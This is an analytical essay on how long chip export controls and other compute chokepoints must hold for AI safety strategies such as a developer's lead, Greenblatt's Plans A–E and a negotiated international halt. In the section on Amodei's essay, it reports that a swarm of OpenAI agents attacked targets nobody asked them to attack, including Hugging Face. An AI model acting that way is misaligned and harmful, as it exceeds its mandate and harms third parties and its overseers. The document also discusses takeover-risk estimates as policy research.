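# How long compute chokepoints must hold under different AI safety strategies

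## What it means for a compute chokepoint to hold

Developers need a great deal of computing power, or compute, to train advanced AI models and run them for users. Only a few companies in a few countries can make the specialised chips that provide it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and with several allies it also restricts sales of the machines and components used to make such chips.

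Several proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on restrictions of this kind. Some would use them to keep a careful developer ahead of its rivals while it learns to control its own systems. Others would use them to enforce an agreed halt to AI development, to back a threat of sabotage, or to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. All need the restrictions to last for some number of years.

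A chokepoint is a stage of the chip supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Denial means keeping a country or group from obtaining a given amount or quality of compute. A chokepoint holds as long as its suppliers can and do keep that country or group below that level. Whether a strategy can work depends on the years needed, which is how long denial must last for the strategy to reach its goal, and the years available, which is how long denial is likely to last.

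### The supply chain, from design to data centre

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia alone accounts for about half of the units and over 66 percent of the computing capacity, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. But design alone makes a poor chokepoint against China, because the Chinese electronics group Huawei designs its own AI chips, the Ascend line. At the design stage, the United States can withhold finished American chips and the software that engineers use to lay out circuits. Huawei plans to replace that software too, though *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and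 International Studies, judges this harder than Huawei's earlier switch to its own phone operating system.

A chip factory, or fab, turns a blueprint into silicon by moving thin silicon discs (wafers) through hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine. This equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, and it comes from American, European and Japanese firms. The most concentrated step is lithography, which prints the circuit pattern with light. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light for the finest patterns, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines, at $150–400 million each. ASML also ships 90 percent of the next best kind, deep ultraviolet immersion machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). A fab without EUV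 can still print fine patterns on these older machines by exposing the same layer two, three or four times. This is slower, costs more and spoils more chips, so denying EUV makes finely patterned chips scarce and expensive but not impossible to make.

TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, for both Nvidia and its American competitors, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. A chip designer that loses access to TSMC has to use a less advanced fab. Huawei, for example, now depends on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, whose best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits roughly 224 million, according to Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

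A fast processor is little use if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component of an AI chip, is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. Without it, a country's processors sit idle or run with slower memory. The United States first limited sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory to all of China in December 2024, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* identified the targets as chip designers such as Huawei and SMIC, which manufactures their chips. In 2026 about half of Huawei's AI chips use a slower type of memory that suits only part of the work of running a model.

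AEI and Epoch AI disagree about which stage matters most. AEI ranks making processors as the most consequential stage and the hardest for China to replicate. Epoch AI finds that memory limits Huawei today and expects the weakness of Huawei's processors to become the main limit from about 2028. Both can be right, because the slowest stage limits output, and which stage is slowest changes over time. Anyone who bases a proposal on a single machine or component therefore has to show that it will still limit output when the strategy depends on it.

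Packaging joins processor and memory on a shared base, and TSMC also does this work for its customers. It is a weaker chokepoint, since IAPS counts packaging and testing among the simpler steps where Chinese equipment already matches foreign equipment. Advanced packages are still difficult to make, and as they grow to hold more silicon, each failure wastes more of it. Epoch AI sees this as a real risk to Huawei's plans.

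The finished chips go into data centres. No single company controls this stage, but the sites are enormous. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, estimated that the leading site in March 2025, Colossus, held $7 billion of hardware and drew as much power as 250,000 households. If the trend at that time continued, the leading site in June 2030 would need 2 million chips. The main concern for denial is that a company that cannot import chips can rent them abroad. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for data centres anywhere in the world that supply more than a set amount of compute to firms headquartered in China, according to *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026), a German investor page that relies on the law firm K&L Gates.

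### Why denying chips works faster than denying machines

A ban on chip sales takes effect within months, but a ban on lithography machine sales takes years. Each chip provides a fixed amount of compute, while a machine that has already been sold can keep producing chips for as long as someone maintains it.

When chip deliveries to a country stop, it keeps the chips it has, but its share of the world's AI compute shrinks as others keep buying. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's count. Roughly a tenth of the compute sold in that time has ended up in China, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports. At that growth rate, a country that held a tenth of the stock and then received and made no more chips would hold about 3 percent after one year and less than 1 percent after two. Its chips would also age. The median time between the release of a leading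 chip and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years.

In practice, chip denial has been slower than this, mainly because the first rules had gaps. Nvidia responded to the first US controls by selling slightly weakened chips in China, until the US government tightened the rules a year later. Heim and Huang (2025), in *DeepSeek*, therefore date real restrictions on chips only from October 2023, and call it premature to declare the controls a failure.

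The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV lithography machines to China since 2019, yet in 2022 SMIC was selling 7-nanometre-generation chips made on older immersion machines. The Netherlands did not extend its controls to the full range of advanced immersion machines until September 2024, and Chinese firms stocked up before then. AEI estimates that they bought close to 90 suitable machines in 2024 alone, enough to process several million wafers at the 7-nanometre level. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million processor dies, and a single wafer yields many dies. AEI's calculation starts from each machine's theoretical maximum speed, so it probably overstates capacity, but the estimate is far above what Huawei's target would require.

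Suppliers can shorten the delay by refusing to service machines they have already sold. ASML's immersion machines need specialist maintenance about every six months. Without it, the share of usable chips from Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article from the Dutch technology news site IO+. The article also reports that China's two big memory makers have enough machines for three years of expansion.

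High-bandwidth memory falls in between, because buyers can stockpile it but their stockpiles run out. News of the American controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington says Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Chinese firms together built up more than 10 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026. The December 2024 rule would therefore have its full effect about two years later.

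Denying chipmaking equipment takes effect slowly, but the target also needs a long time to overcome it. ASML took 17 years and spent €6 billion to bring EUV lithography to market, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. A strategy that needs quick results therefore has to rely on denying chips, while one that needs denial to last also has to deny equipment, starting well in advance.

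### Denial by degree

CSIS describes the aim of export controls as raising the barriers to entry, and almost nobody expects them to cut a large country off completely. A country under these controls can fall short in the volume, quality or cost-efficiency of its compute, and the sizes of these shortfalls can differ widely, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show. The last row uses H100-equivalents, which measure compute as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022.

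| Measure (2026) | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | about 4× |
| Peak speed of one chip, Ascend 950 against B300 (quadrillion low-precision operations per second) | 2 | 13.5 | about 7× |
| Peak speed per dollar (trillion operations per second) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4× |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (gigabytes per second) | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
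| Total output (H100-equivalents) | 0.88 million | 23 million | about 25× |

The per-dollar rows assume the Huawei chip costs $20,000, though it has no authoritative price yet. They also leave out Nvidia's software lead, which probably widens the gap in real use. Even so, Huawei is much closer on cost than on total output. Chinese developers who cannot get Western chips can train on domestic ones if they accept a penalty, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that some will.

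Estimates of the gap vary with what the analyst counts. IAPS puts China's 2026 output of AI chips at 1–2 percent of that of US companies, while Epoch AI puts Huawei's at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's alone. Epoch AI's estimate includes chips that Huawei builds with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, it drops to around 1 percent.

Whether a compute chokepoint is holding depends on whether a strategy needs the target to stay behind or to stay below a fixed level. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For a strategy that needs an American lead, denial looks strong. But CSIS estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 25,000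 chips. If the goal had been to keep China from reaching that level, denial would already have failed. National totals can also mislead, because a rival needs only one laboratory with enough chips in one place, and CSIS expects China to concentrate its supply for that purpose.

### Four questions to ask of any proposal

Proposals to restrict compute often do not specify what is denied, to whom, from when, and until what event. These details determine how long the restrictions can last.

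"Advanced chips" is too vague a description of what a chokepoint denies. A limit on the performance of each chip doesn't limit the number of chips, and Chinese firms bought about 790,000 of Nvidia's weakened chips before the US tightened its export controls in 2023. A limit on chipmaking machines doesn't affect those already delivered, and a limit on exports doesn't prevent firms from renting compute abroad.

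The target may be a company, a country or the whole world. American controls rely heavily on a list of named companies, so affiliates that are not on the list can buy what the listed firm cannot. IAPS describes Huawei using networks of such affiliates to obtain immersion machines. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* instead proposes ending the production of new AI chips for everyone, including the supplying countries. The essay is from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping work on superintelligent AI everywhere. Suppliers who give up their own use of a technology have different reasons to stay in or leave an agreement than suppliers who only withhold it from a rival.

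Every control has at least two starting dates, the day the rule takes effect and the day the shortage begins, and the memory case shows that these can be two years apart. The end date gets even less attention. CSIS complains that export controls lack well-defined measures of success, which leaves them open to drift. A safety strategy needs a defined end point, because the event that ends the need for denial determines how many years the chokepoint must hold. That event might be a proof that a safety method works or the signing of a treaty with inspections. The essay on shutting down AI development discusses a period of decades, though it acknowledges uncertainty about where the dangerous thresholds lie.

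### How denial ends

Denial can end because the suppliers stop cooperating, because the target builds a substitute, or because the capability comes to need less compute.

The country that organised a chokepoint may be the one that loosens it, as the United States partly did with its chip rules in late 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would supply more compute than China could make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. On that estimate, one licensing decision could undo two or more years of denial. Allies may also decline to match the controls. In November 2026 the Dutch government formally rejected an American bill that would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match US limits on lithography machines.

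The best-known substitute is Huawei's Mate60 Pro phone. American controls had effectively cut Huawei off from 5G phone chips, but in 2023 it launched this 5G phone with a processor made by SMIC, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. A substitute need not be as good as the original. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as a fifth of the chips are usable, and Huawei has accepted such terms. A substitute also need not copy the original. CSIS points out that Chinese carmakers came to lead in electric vehicles without ever mastering the combustion engine.

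The third route is greater algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits better memory management and synthetic training data. DeepSeek's chief executive has nonetheless said that his company's problem is the chip bans, not money. These accounts are compatible because a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for a given capability for everyone who has the algorithm, including the leader. It can therefore defeat a strategy that tries to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, while barely affecting a strategy that only needs a lead.

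### Counting the years from the right date

The usual mistake in judging these strategies is to count the years of denial from today. Many of them need the years after dangerous AI arrives, because only then can developers study the systems they have to make safe, or because only then does a rival's access become dangerous. Write *A* for the year in which dangerous AI arrives, *E* for the year in which denial ends and *N* for the years needed. The strategy works only if

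*E* − *A* ≥ *N*.

Suppose, for illustration, that denial ends in 2032 and a strategy needs four years of denial after dangerous AI arrives. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, the strategy has exactly the four years it needs. If it arrives in 2030, the strategy has only two years and fails, even though the chokepoint held for as long as its supporters predicted. Counting from the end of 2026 would hide this failure, because denial would last more than five years and seem to leave over a year to spare. Nobody knows *A*, the date dangerous AI arrives, which is why CSIS warns policymakers against celebrating early victories in a contest that may have only just begun.

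Denying a rival compute before *A* still widens the gap at the start of the critical period, because compute it could not buy in 2026 will be missing from its stock in 2028. Early denial also gives the rival a reason to start on substitutes sooner, which is one of the Dutch government's objections to the American bill. If a government bans machine sales a decade early, much of the rival's catch-up time, the years it needs to produce its own substitute in useful volume, may pass before the strategy needs it. But if the government waits until dangerous AI appears, the rival will already have installed years' worth of production capacity.

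## How much lead alignment work needs

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. One alignment strategy relies on a lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in AI capability. The leader develops its systems to about the limit of what it can control, then stops or slows down and puts its researchers and chips to work on alignment before the nearest rival catches up. Denying that rival compute lengthens the lead, which gives the leader more time for alignment.

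A leader that stops completely can stay stopped only as long as its lead lasts. Slowing down gives it the same extra time for alignment, spread over a longer period. Suppose the lead is ten months and the leader continues at half its usual pace. The rival catches up after twenty months, by which time the leader has made ten months' worth of progress and has had ten extra months for alignment, the same as a full stop would have given it. Whether the strategy can work therefore depends on how many months alignment needs and how many months of lead the leader can get by denying rivals compute.

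### Stated needs, from two months to many years

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities by how much political will each requires and how much time each provides for safety work (*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, 2025).

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Extensive safety investment while capability grows slowly and under control |
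| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Focused safety efforts |
| C | The leading AI company, out of its own lead | 2–9 months | Alignment work aimed at a fast, possibly rough handoff to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none | Getting useful research out of AI systems and preparing a plausibly safe handoff, on limited compute |
| E | Nobody | None | Building the political will for a better plan |

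A handoff is the point at which a developer lets its AI systems take over the work of making their successors safe. Plan C aims for one because human researchers are unlikely to solve the whole problem in a few months, but they might make one generation of systems trustworthy and competent enough to carry on. A company that pauses early has only weak systems to study and gets little help from them. If it pauses late, its systems can do much of the research, but they are harder to control. The company also has to save some of its lead, because the systems need time to continue the work after the handoff.

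Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one forecaster's judgements. The plans also differ in more than time, since a government willing to secure several years would probably supervise the companies more closely as well. The gap between the two estimates therefore overstates what extra years alone would achieve. Greenblatt advises working mainly on Plans C and D, which places the responsibility on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

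Only Plans B and C depend on a lead of useful length, and other advocates of a lead have asked for amounts in the same range. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for one in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that with a two-month lead the United States would race through the development of superintelligence with no margin for safety, whereas a two-year lead would let it give up some of that time for safety, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the period when AI systems rapidly build better ones. He thought a treaty between evenly matched rivals would be unstable, because a secret crash programme could win a decisive advantage within months. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal only once it was clear that China would lose.

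In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips, and that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting them. If the controls held, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI systems can help build smarter ones, he thought this temporary lead might become durable. His main concern was military power, and he gave no figure for the lead that safety work needs. By January 2026 he was asking democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to the summary of a later essay in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.

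Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) sets a target of a 12 to 24 month lead over China by 2028, so that China would match an American model of that year only in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends. The paper says that close competition would discourage companies and governments from taking safety measures, but it presents the lead mainly as time for democracies to set rules and norms. It does not estimate how much of the lead should go to alignment.

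In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) asked for a delay in the arrival of dangerous systems, which is different from a lead over rivals. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. A country can delay by two years without falling behind only if its rivals delay too or start more than two years behind. He explained that he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so they offered little to learn about aligning dangerous systems. He now considers current models extremely informative, and he cites the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He would use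 the extra time for better-run laboratories, alignment, interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model) and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks a lead of a year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He and his colleagues want a pause in AI research followed by an international deal. Only if the deal fails would they rely on a lead, with the United States developing AI as slowly as it can without losing to China while trying to slow China down. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a slowdown succeeds. The leading American company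 stops relying on a system its researchers distrust and builds a more transparent one, while the government gives it the compute of its domestic competitors so that it stays ahead.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how much of the problem remains. Amodei expects researchers to learn most of what they need from today's models. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up the research. The group's plan for an international slowdown assumes the same. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, write that its advocates consider alignment probably solvable, "but not in three months". No experiment has settled the disagreement, because nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system. A government planning a denial strategy has to choose between estimates that differ by a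 factor of five or more.

### From a compute ratio to a lead

Denial changes how much compute each side has, and a short calculation turns that into time. Effective compute is the quantity of compute a developer has multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Let the leader have *R* times as much of it as the follower, and let both sides' effective compute grow by a factor *G* each year. After *t* years the follower has *G*ᵗ/*R* times the leader's starting amount. It reaches the leader's starting point when *G*ᵗ = *R*, so

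lead in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*G*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, take a tenfold ratio, with hardware growing fivefold and algorithms improving threefold a year, so that *G* is 15. The lead is 2.30/2.71, or 0.85 years, which is about ten months. If the ratio is only four, the lead is about six months.

These illustrative numbers rest on the strong assumptions that capability depends only on effective compute and that both sides grow at the same rate, put the same share of their compute into their best model and know the same algorithms. The growth rate is also uncertain. Combining Epoch AI's figure of 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's stock of AI compute with threefold yearly improvement in algorithms makes *G* about 10. In his 2025 essay, Amodei guessed that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, which would shorten the lead slightly. If AI systems took over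 AI research, algorithms might improve much faster. The last column of the table below assumes an arbitrary thirtyfold improvement a year and fivefold hardware growth, which makes *G* 150.

| Ratio *R* | Lead if *G* = 10 | Lead if *G* = 15 | Lead if *G* = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 7 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months |
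| 100 | 24 months | 20 months | 11 months |

Because of the logarithm, the required compute ratio grows exponentially with the length of the lead. With *G* at 15, a one-year lead requires a ratio of 15, a two-year lead 225, and a three-year lead more than 3,000. Plan C's lead of two to nine months needs a ratio of about 1.6 to 8, which chip controls can plausibly provide. Plan B needs a ratio of at least 15. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. By this formula, that ratio gives a lead of under 11 months, below the company's target of 12 to 24 months.

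In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses a more generous conversion, equating a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. One year fits the formula if *G* is 10. Two years would require effective compute to grow only a little more than threefold a year, which is roughly the growth from hardware alone, without better algorithms. His comparison of policies holds with either figure. He estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, which would lower a tenfold advantage to about 9.8. With *G* at 15, that would shorten the lead by less than three days. Large-scale chip sales to China would cut the advantage to about twofold and shorten the lead by seven months.

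The leader can extend its lead beyond ten months if it also has better algorithms and keeps them secret. Situational Awareness guesses that the American advantage in algorithms might become equivalent to having a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. Combined with ten times the compute, that would make *R* 100 or 1,000, and the lead 20 or 31 months. Under the formula, this is the only way a plausible chip advantage can reach the middle of Plan B, and it stops working as soon as the follower learns the algorithms.

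When AI systems speed up progress, a ratio of ten still represents the same distance in capability, but the follower covers it in fewer months. Human researchers then have less time, while AI systems doing research get more done each month. The value of a lead under Plan C therefore depends on how much alignment work AI systems can do and how much of it people have to check.

### The gap in 2026

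Estimates of the actual gap between American and Chinese models are shorter than ten months, or at least vaguer. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that China's best models trailed the American frontier "by several months or more" on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks. A month later, Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months" and said such estimates were necessarily uncertain. In October, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, also took the American lead in AI research to be a few months.

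All three compare models that outsiders can test, or developers' impressions of them, so unreleased models on either side could change the comparisons. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, and reports that Chinese laboratories now also keep their best models to themselves. Still, there is no sign of the gap growing quickly. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek-V3, then the most impressive Chinese model, came close to American models seven to ten months older.

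Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, which would give a lead of almost ten months in the formula with *G* at 15. The observed lead is shorter, plausibly because the United States divides its compute among several competing companies. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. With that ratio, the formula gives a lead of between five and six months, which is about what observers report. Both numbers are rough, so the match may be luck, but it suggests that national ratios overstate the lead that any one developer can use.

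Copying also shortens the gap. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also says they get around hardware controls, citing American prosecutors' charges against three people for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Each of these would make the effective ratio smaller than a count of legally sold chips implies.

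### Whether the leader would spend it

A lead doesn't help alignment if the leader uses it to get further ahead. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposes slowing down and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". If a government wants a lead mainly to win, denying rivals compute may succeed completely and still leave no time for safety work.

Companies have shown some willingness, though on a small scale. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. His proposals for legislation include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, in which a markedly more capable model may not help to build its successors, and Anthropic has committed to an experimental period of 14 days. Lifland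 and his colleagues estimated what these would achieve with a model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027, for every improvement | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14 day waiting period throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The delays are medians of wide distributions. Even so, if China continued at full speed, the longer waiting period would use up most of a lead of several months and provide only as much time as the low end of Plan C. This is why Amodei wants governments to pursue coordination with China, even though he doubts how far it can go.

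Parrack has a reply that doesn't need China's cooperation. A laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast, because extra compute runs more experiments and more AI researchers, though with diminishing returns. If so, the American laboratory could match the compute its Chinese rival uses for research with less than a third of its own, keep its lead, and devote the rest to safety and security. On these figures, work that would take one year at full speed would take 1.9 years, so the laboratory would gain almost eleven months without losing any of its lead. Careful work may also slow a laboratory less than it seems to, since OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

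The evidence so far doesn't show such an advantage in speed. If American laboratories had been working 1.9 times as fast, the gap should have widened by most of a year between early 2025 and late 2026, but the estimates hardly moved. Perhaps Chinese laboratories made up most of the difference by copying, or compute matters less to research speed than Parrack assumes. He expects extra compute to increase research speed more as AI systems do more of the research. Until that happens, a leader that plans to use "free" time risks using up its actual lead.

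### Competitors at home

The leading company's closest competitor may also be American, and export controls would not slow it down. A company that is six months ahead of China and one month ahead of its nearest American competitor can pause for only one month before that competitor overtakes it. Its investors and customers will care about the American competitor first.

Coordination between companies would solve this, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms are legally difficult and would need the government's support. In his plan, Anthropic first gives independent evaluators employee-like access to its work, so that others can verify any promise to slow down. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that the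 industry needs to pace itself. Verification matters more than this endorsement, because a company can easily promise to slow down and then find it hard to do so.

A government could also merge the competitors' compute, as it does in *AI 2027*. This would lengthen the lead substantially if China concentrated its chips in one project, as CSIS expects. Suppose the United States has nine times China's compute but splits it evenly among four companies, while China uses all of its own for a single project. Each American company then has only 2.25 times its rival's compute, and the lead is under four months. Merging the four would restore the ratio of nine and bring the lead to nearly ten months. That gain is larger than the roughly three months that doubling the national ratio would add. Such a merger is the sort of action that separates Plan B from Plan C, and it requires a government that already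 takes the danger seriously.

### Stolen methods

If China steals an American model's weights (its parameters), the American lead in capability disappears that day. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" under current security and cites a 2024 RAND study, which found that the leading labs would need help to withstand state attackers. Stealing algorithms does less damage, but it removes the part of the lead that doesn't come from compute. In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that the key algorithms are simple enough to explain in an hour-long phone call. His greatest fear was that a rival would steal an automated AI researcher, run it less cautiously and reach superintelligence before the country that built it.

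Denying a rival compute still limits the damage from model theft. A thief with a ninth of the owner's compute can run only about a ninth as many copies of the model, so the owner can put more AI workers into its economy and more into defending against cyberattacks. Anthropic adds that distillation itself needs a minimum of compute, so tighter chip controls would also make copying harder. Both points matter more to national security than to alignment, because a rival that has stolen a model can train it further and lose control of it whether it runs one million copies or nine million.

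Slowing down can also help with security, because a laboratory that isn't racing has time to protect its model weights. Parrack counts this among the benefits of pacing. But security has to come early. A leader that waits to secure its systems until they are dangerous will have to do that work in months it had reserved for alignment.

### Years of denial for a few months of lead

A plan that needs a nine-month lead requires denying the follower chips for more than nine months, because the follower must already be short of compute when dangerous AI arrives. If a stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of it is less than a year old and about 90 percent is less than two years old. The compute ratio at the start of the critical period therefore depends mostly on sales in the previous two years. Denial must then continue for the whole pause. In total, it must last from roughly two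 years before dangerous AI arrives until up to one year after under Plan C, or one to three years after under Plan B.

Interrupting chip denial would quickly shrink the leader's advantage. If a country with a tenth of the leader's chip stock could suddenly buy as many new chips as the leader for one year, the leader's stock would grow from 10 units to 33 and the follower's from 1 to 24. The ratio between them would fall from 10 to about 1.4, and a ten-month lead would fall to less than two months. Nobody expects sales on quite that scale, but the example shows how little past denial protects a lead once denial stops.

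It is less clear when the leader could safely stop denying its rival compute. After the pause, the leader may have a well-aligned system while its rival is about to build one that isn't. If the alignment method adds little delay or expense, the leader can publish it and competitors will have good reason to use it. Amodei relies on this mechanism within the industry, saying that published safety techniques spread from one company to others. If the method makes systems much slower or more expensive, a rival in a hurry may leave it out. The leader would then have to use its advantage to negotiate an agreement, as Aschenbrenner proposed, or keep the rival short of compute until the method becomes less of a burden. That could take any number of years, however short the pause was.

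## How long a negotiated halt or slowdown must last

A country that pauses AI development alone uses up its lead month by month. If the United States and China pause together, neither has to stay ahead of the other, and the pause can last as long as both keep the agreement and no third party overtakes them. The agreement therefore has to hold for as long as the pause is needed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide stop to work on superintelligence. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of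 years. A longer pause requires keeping chips from countries that have not joined.

Their report contains a draft treaty for a halt, an agreed stop to the development of more capable AI. The most detailed plan for a slowdown, in which development continues at an agreed pace under supervision, is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. This scenario sets out the group's recommendations year by year, under the name Plan A. The Effective Altruism Forum's *ai 2040 plan a thread* lists Lifland and Greenblatt among its six authors and proposes a slowdown of about ten years, the same length as the Plan A in Greenblatt's own list.

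### What the chokepoint is for once China signs

Chip denial gives China a reason to want a treaty. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the Plan A scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China signs because it shares American worries about the speed of AI and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The group behind the scenario adds that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States had lost its lead. For this purpose, denial has to work only until the signing, around 2029 or 2030 in the scenario.

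After the signing, the two governments use the same concentration of supply to count chips. Inspectors at the few factories involved can follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. China's own chipmakers are inspected too. If China built its own EUV lithography machines, that would end a strategy of denial, but under a treaty it would only give inspectors more factories to visit.

Treaty members continue to deny chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty for as long as it lasts. This takes longer than getting China to negotiate, but it is easier in one respect. China is the country most able to build substitutes for Western chips and machines, and it would now be helping to withhold them.

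### MIRI's draft treaty: a halt without an end date

In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries join. The two sit on an executive council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body under it runs the inspections. The main rules concern the size of training runs, measured by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time it would take on 16 H100-equivalents |
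|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |
| More than 10²³, to modify a model older than the treaty | Banned | More than ten weeks |

The ban's threshold is slightly below the compute used to train the leading open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year, and people could keep using them because nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

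The last column of the table shows why the draft limits hardware. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility monitored by inspectors. A group with an unmonitored cluster at the limit would need two years for a banned training run, whereas a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish one in under three hours. Governments would have 120 days to register and gather all clusters above the limit. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find the largest clusters on the first day, but allow two years for those with fewer than 100 chips.

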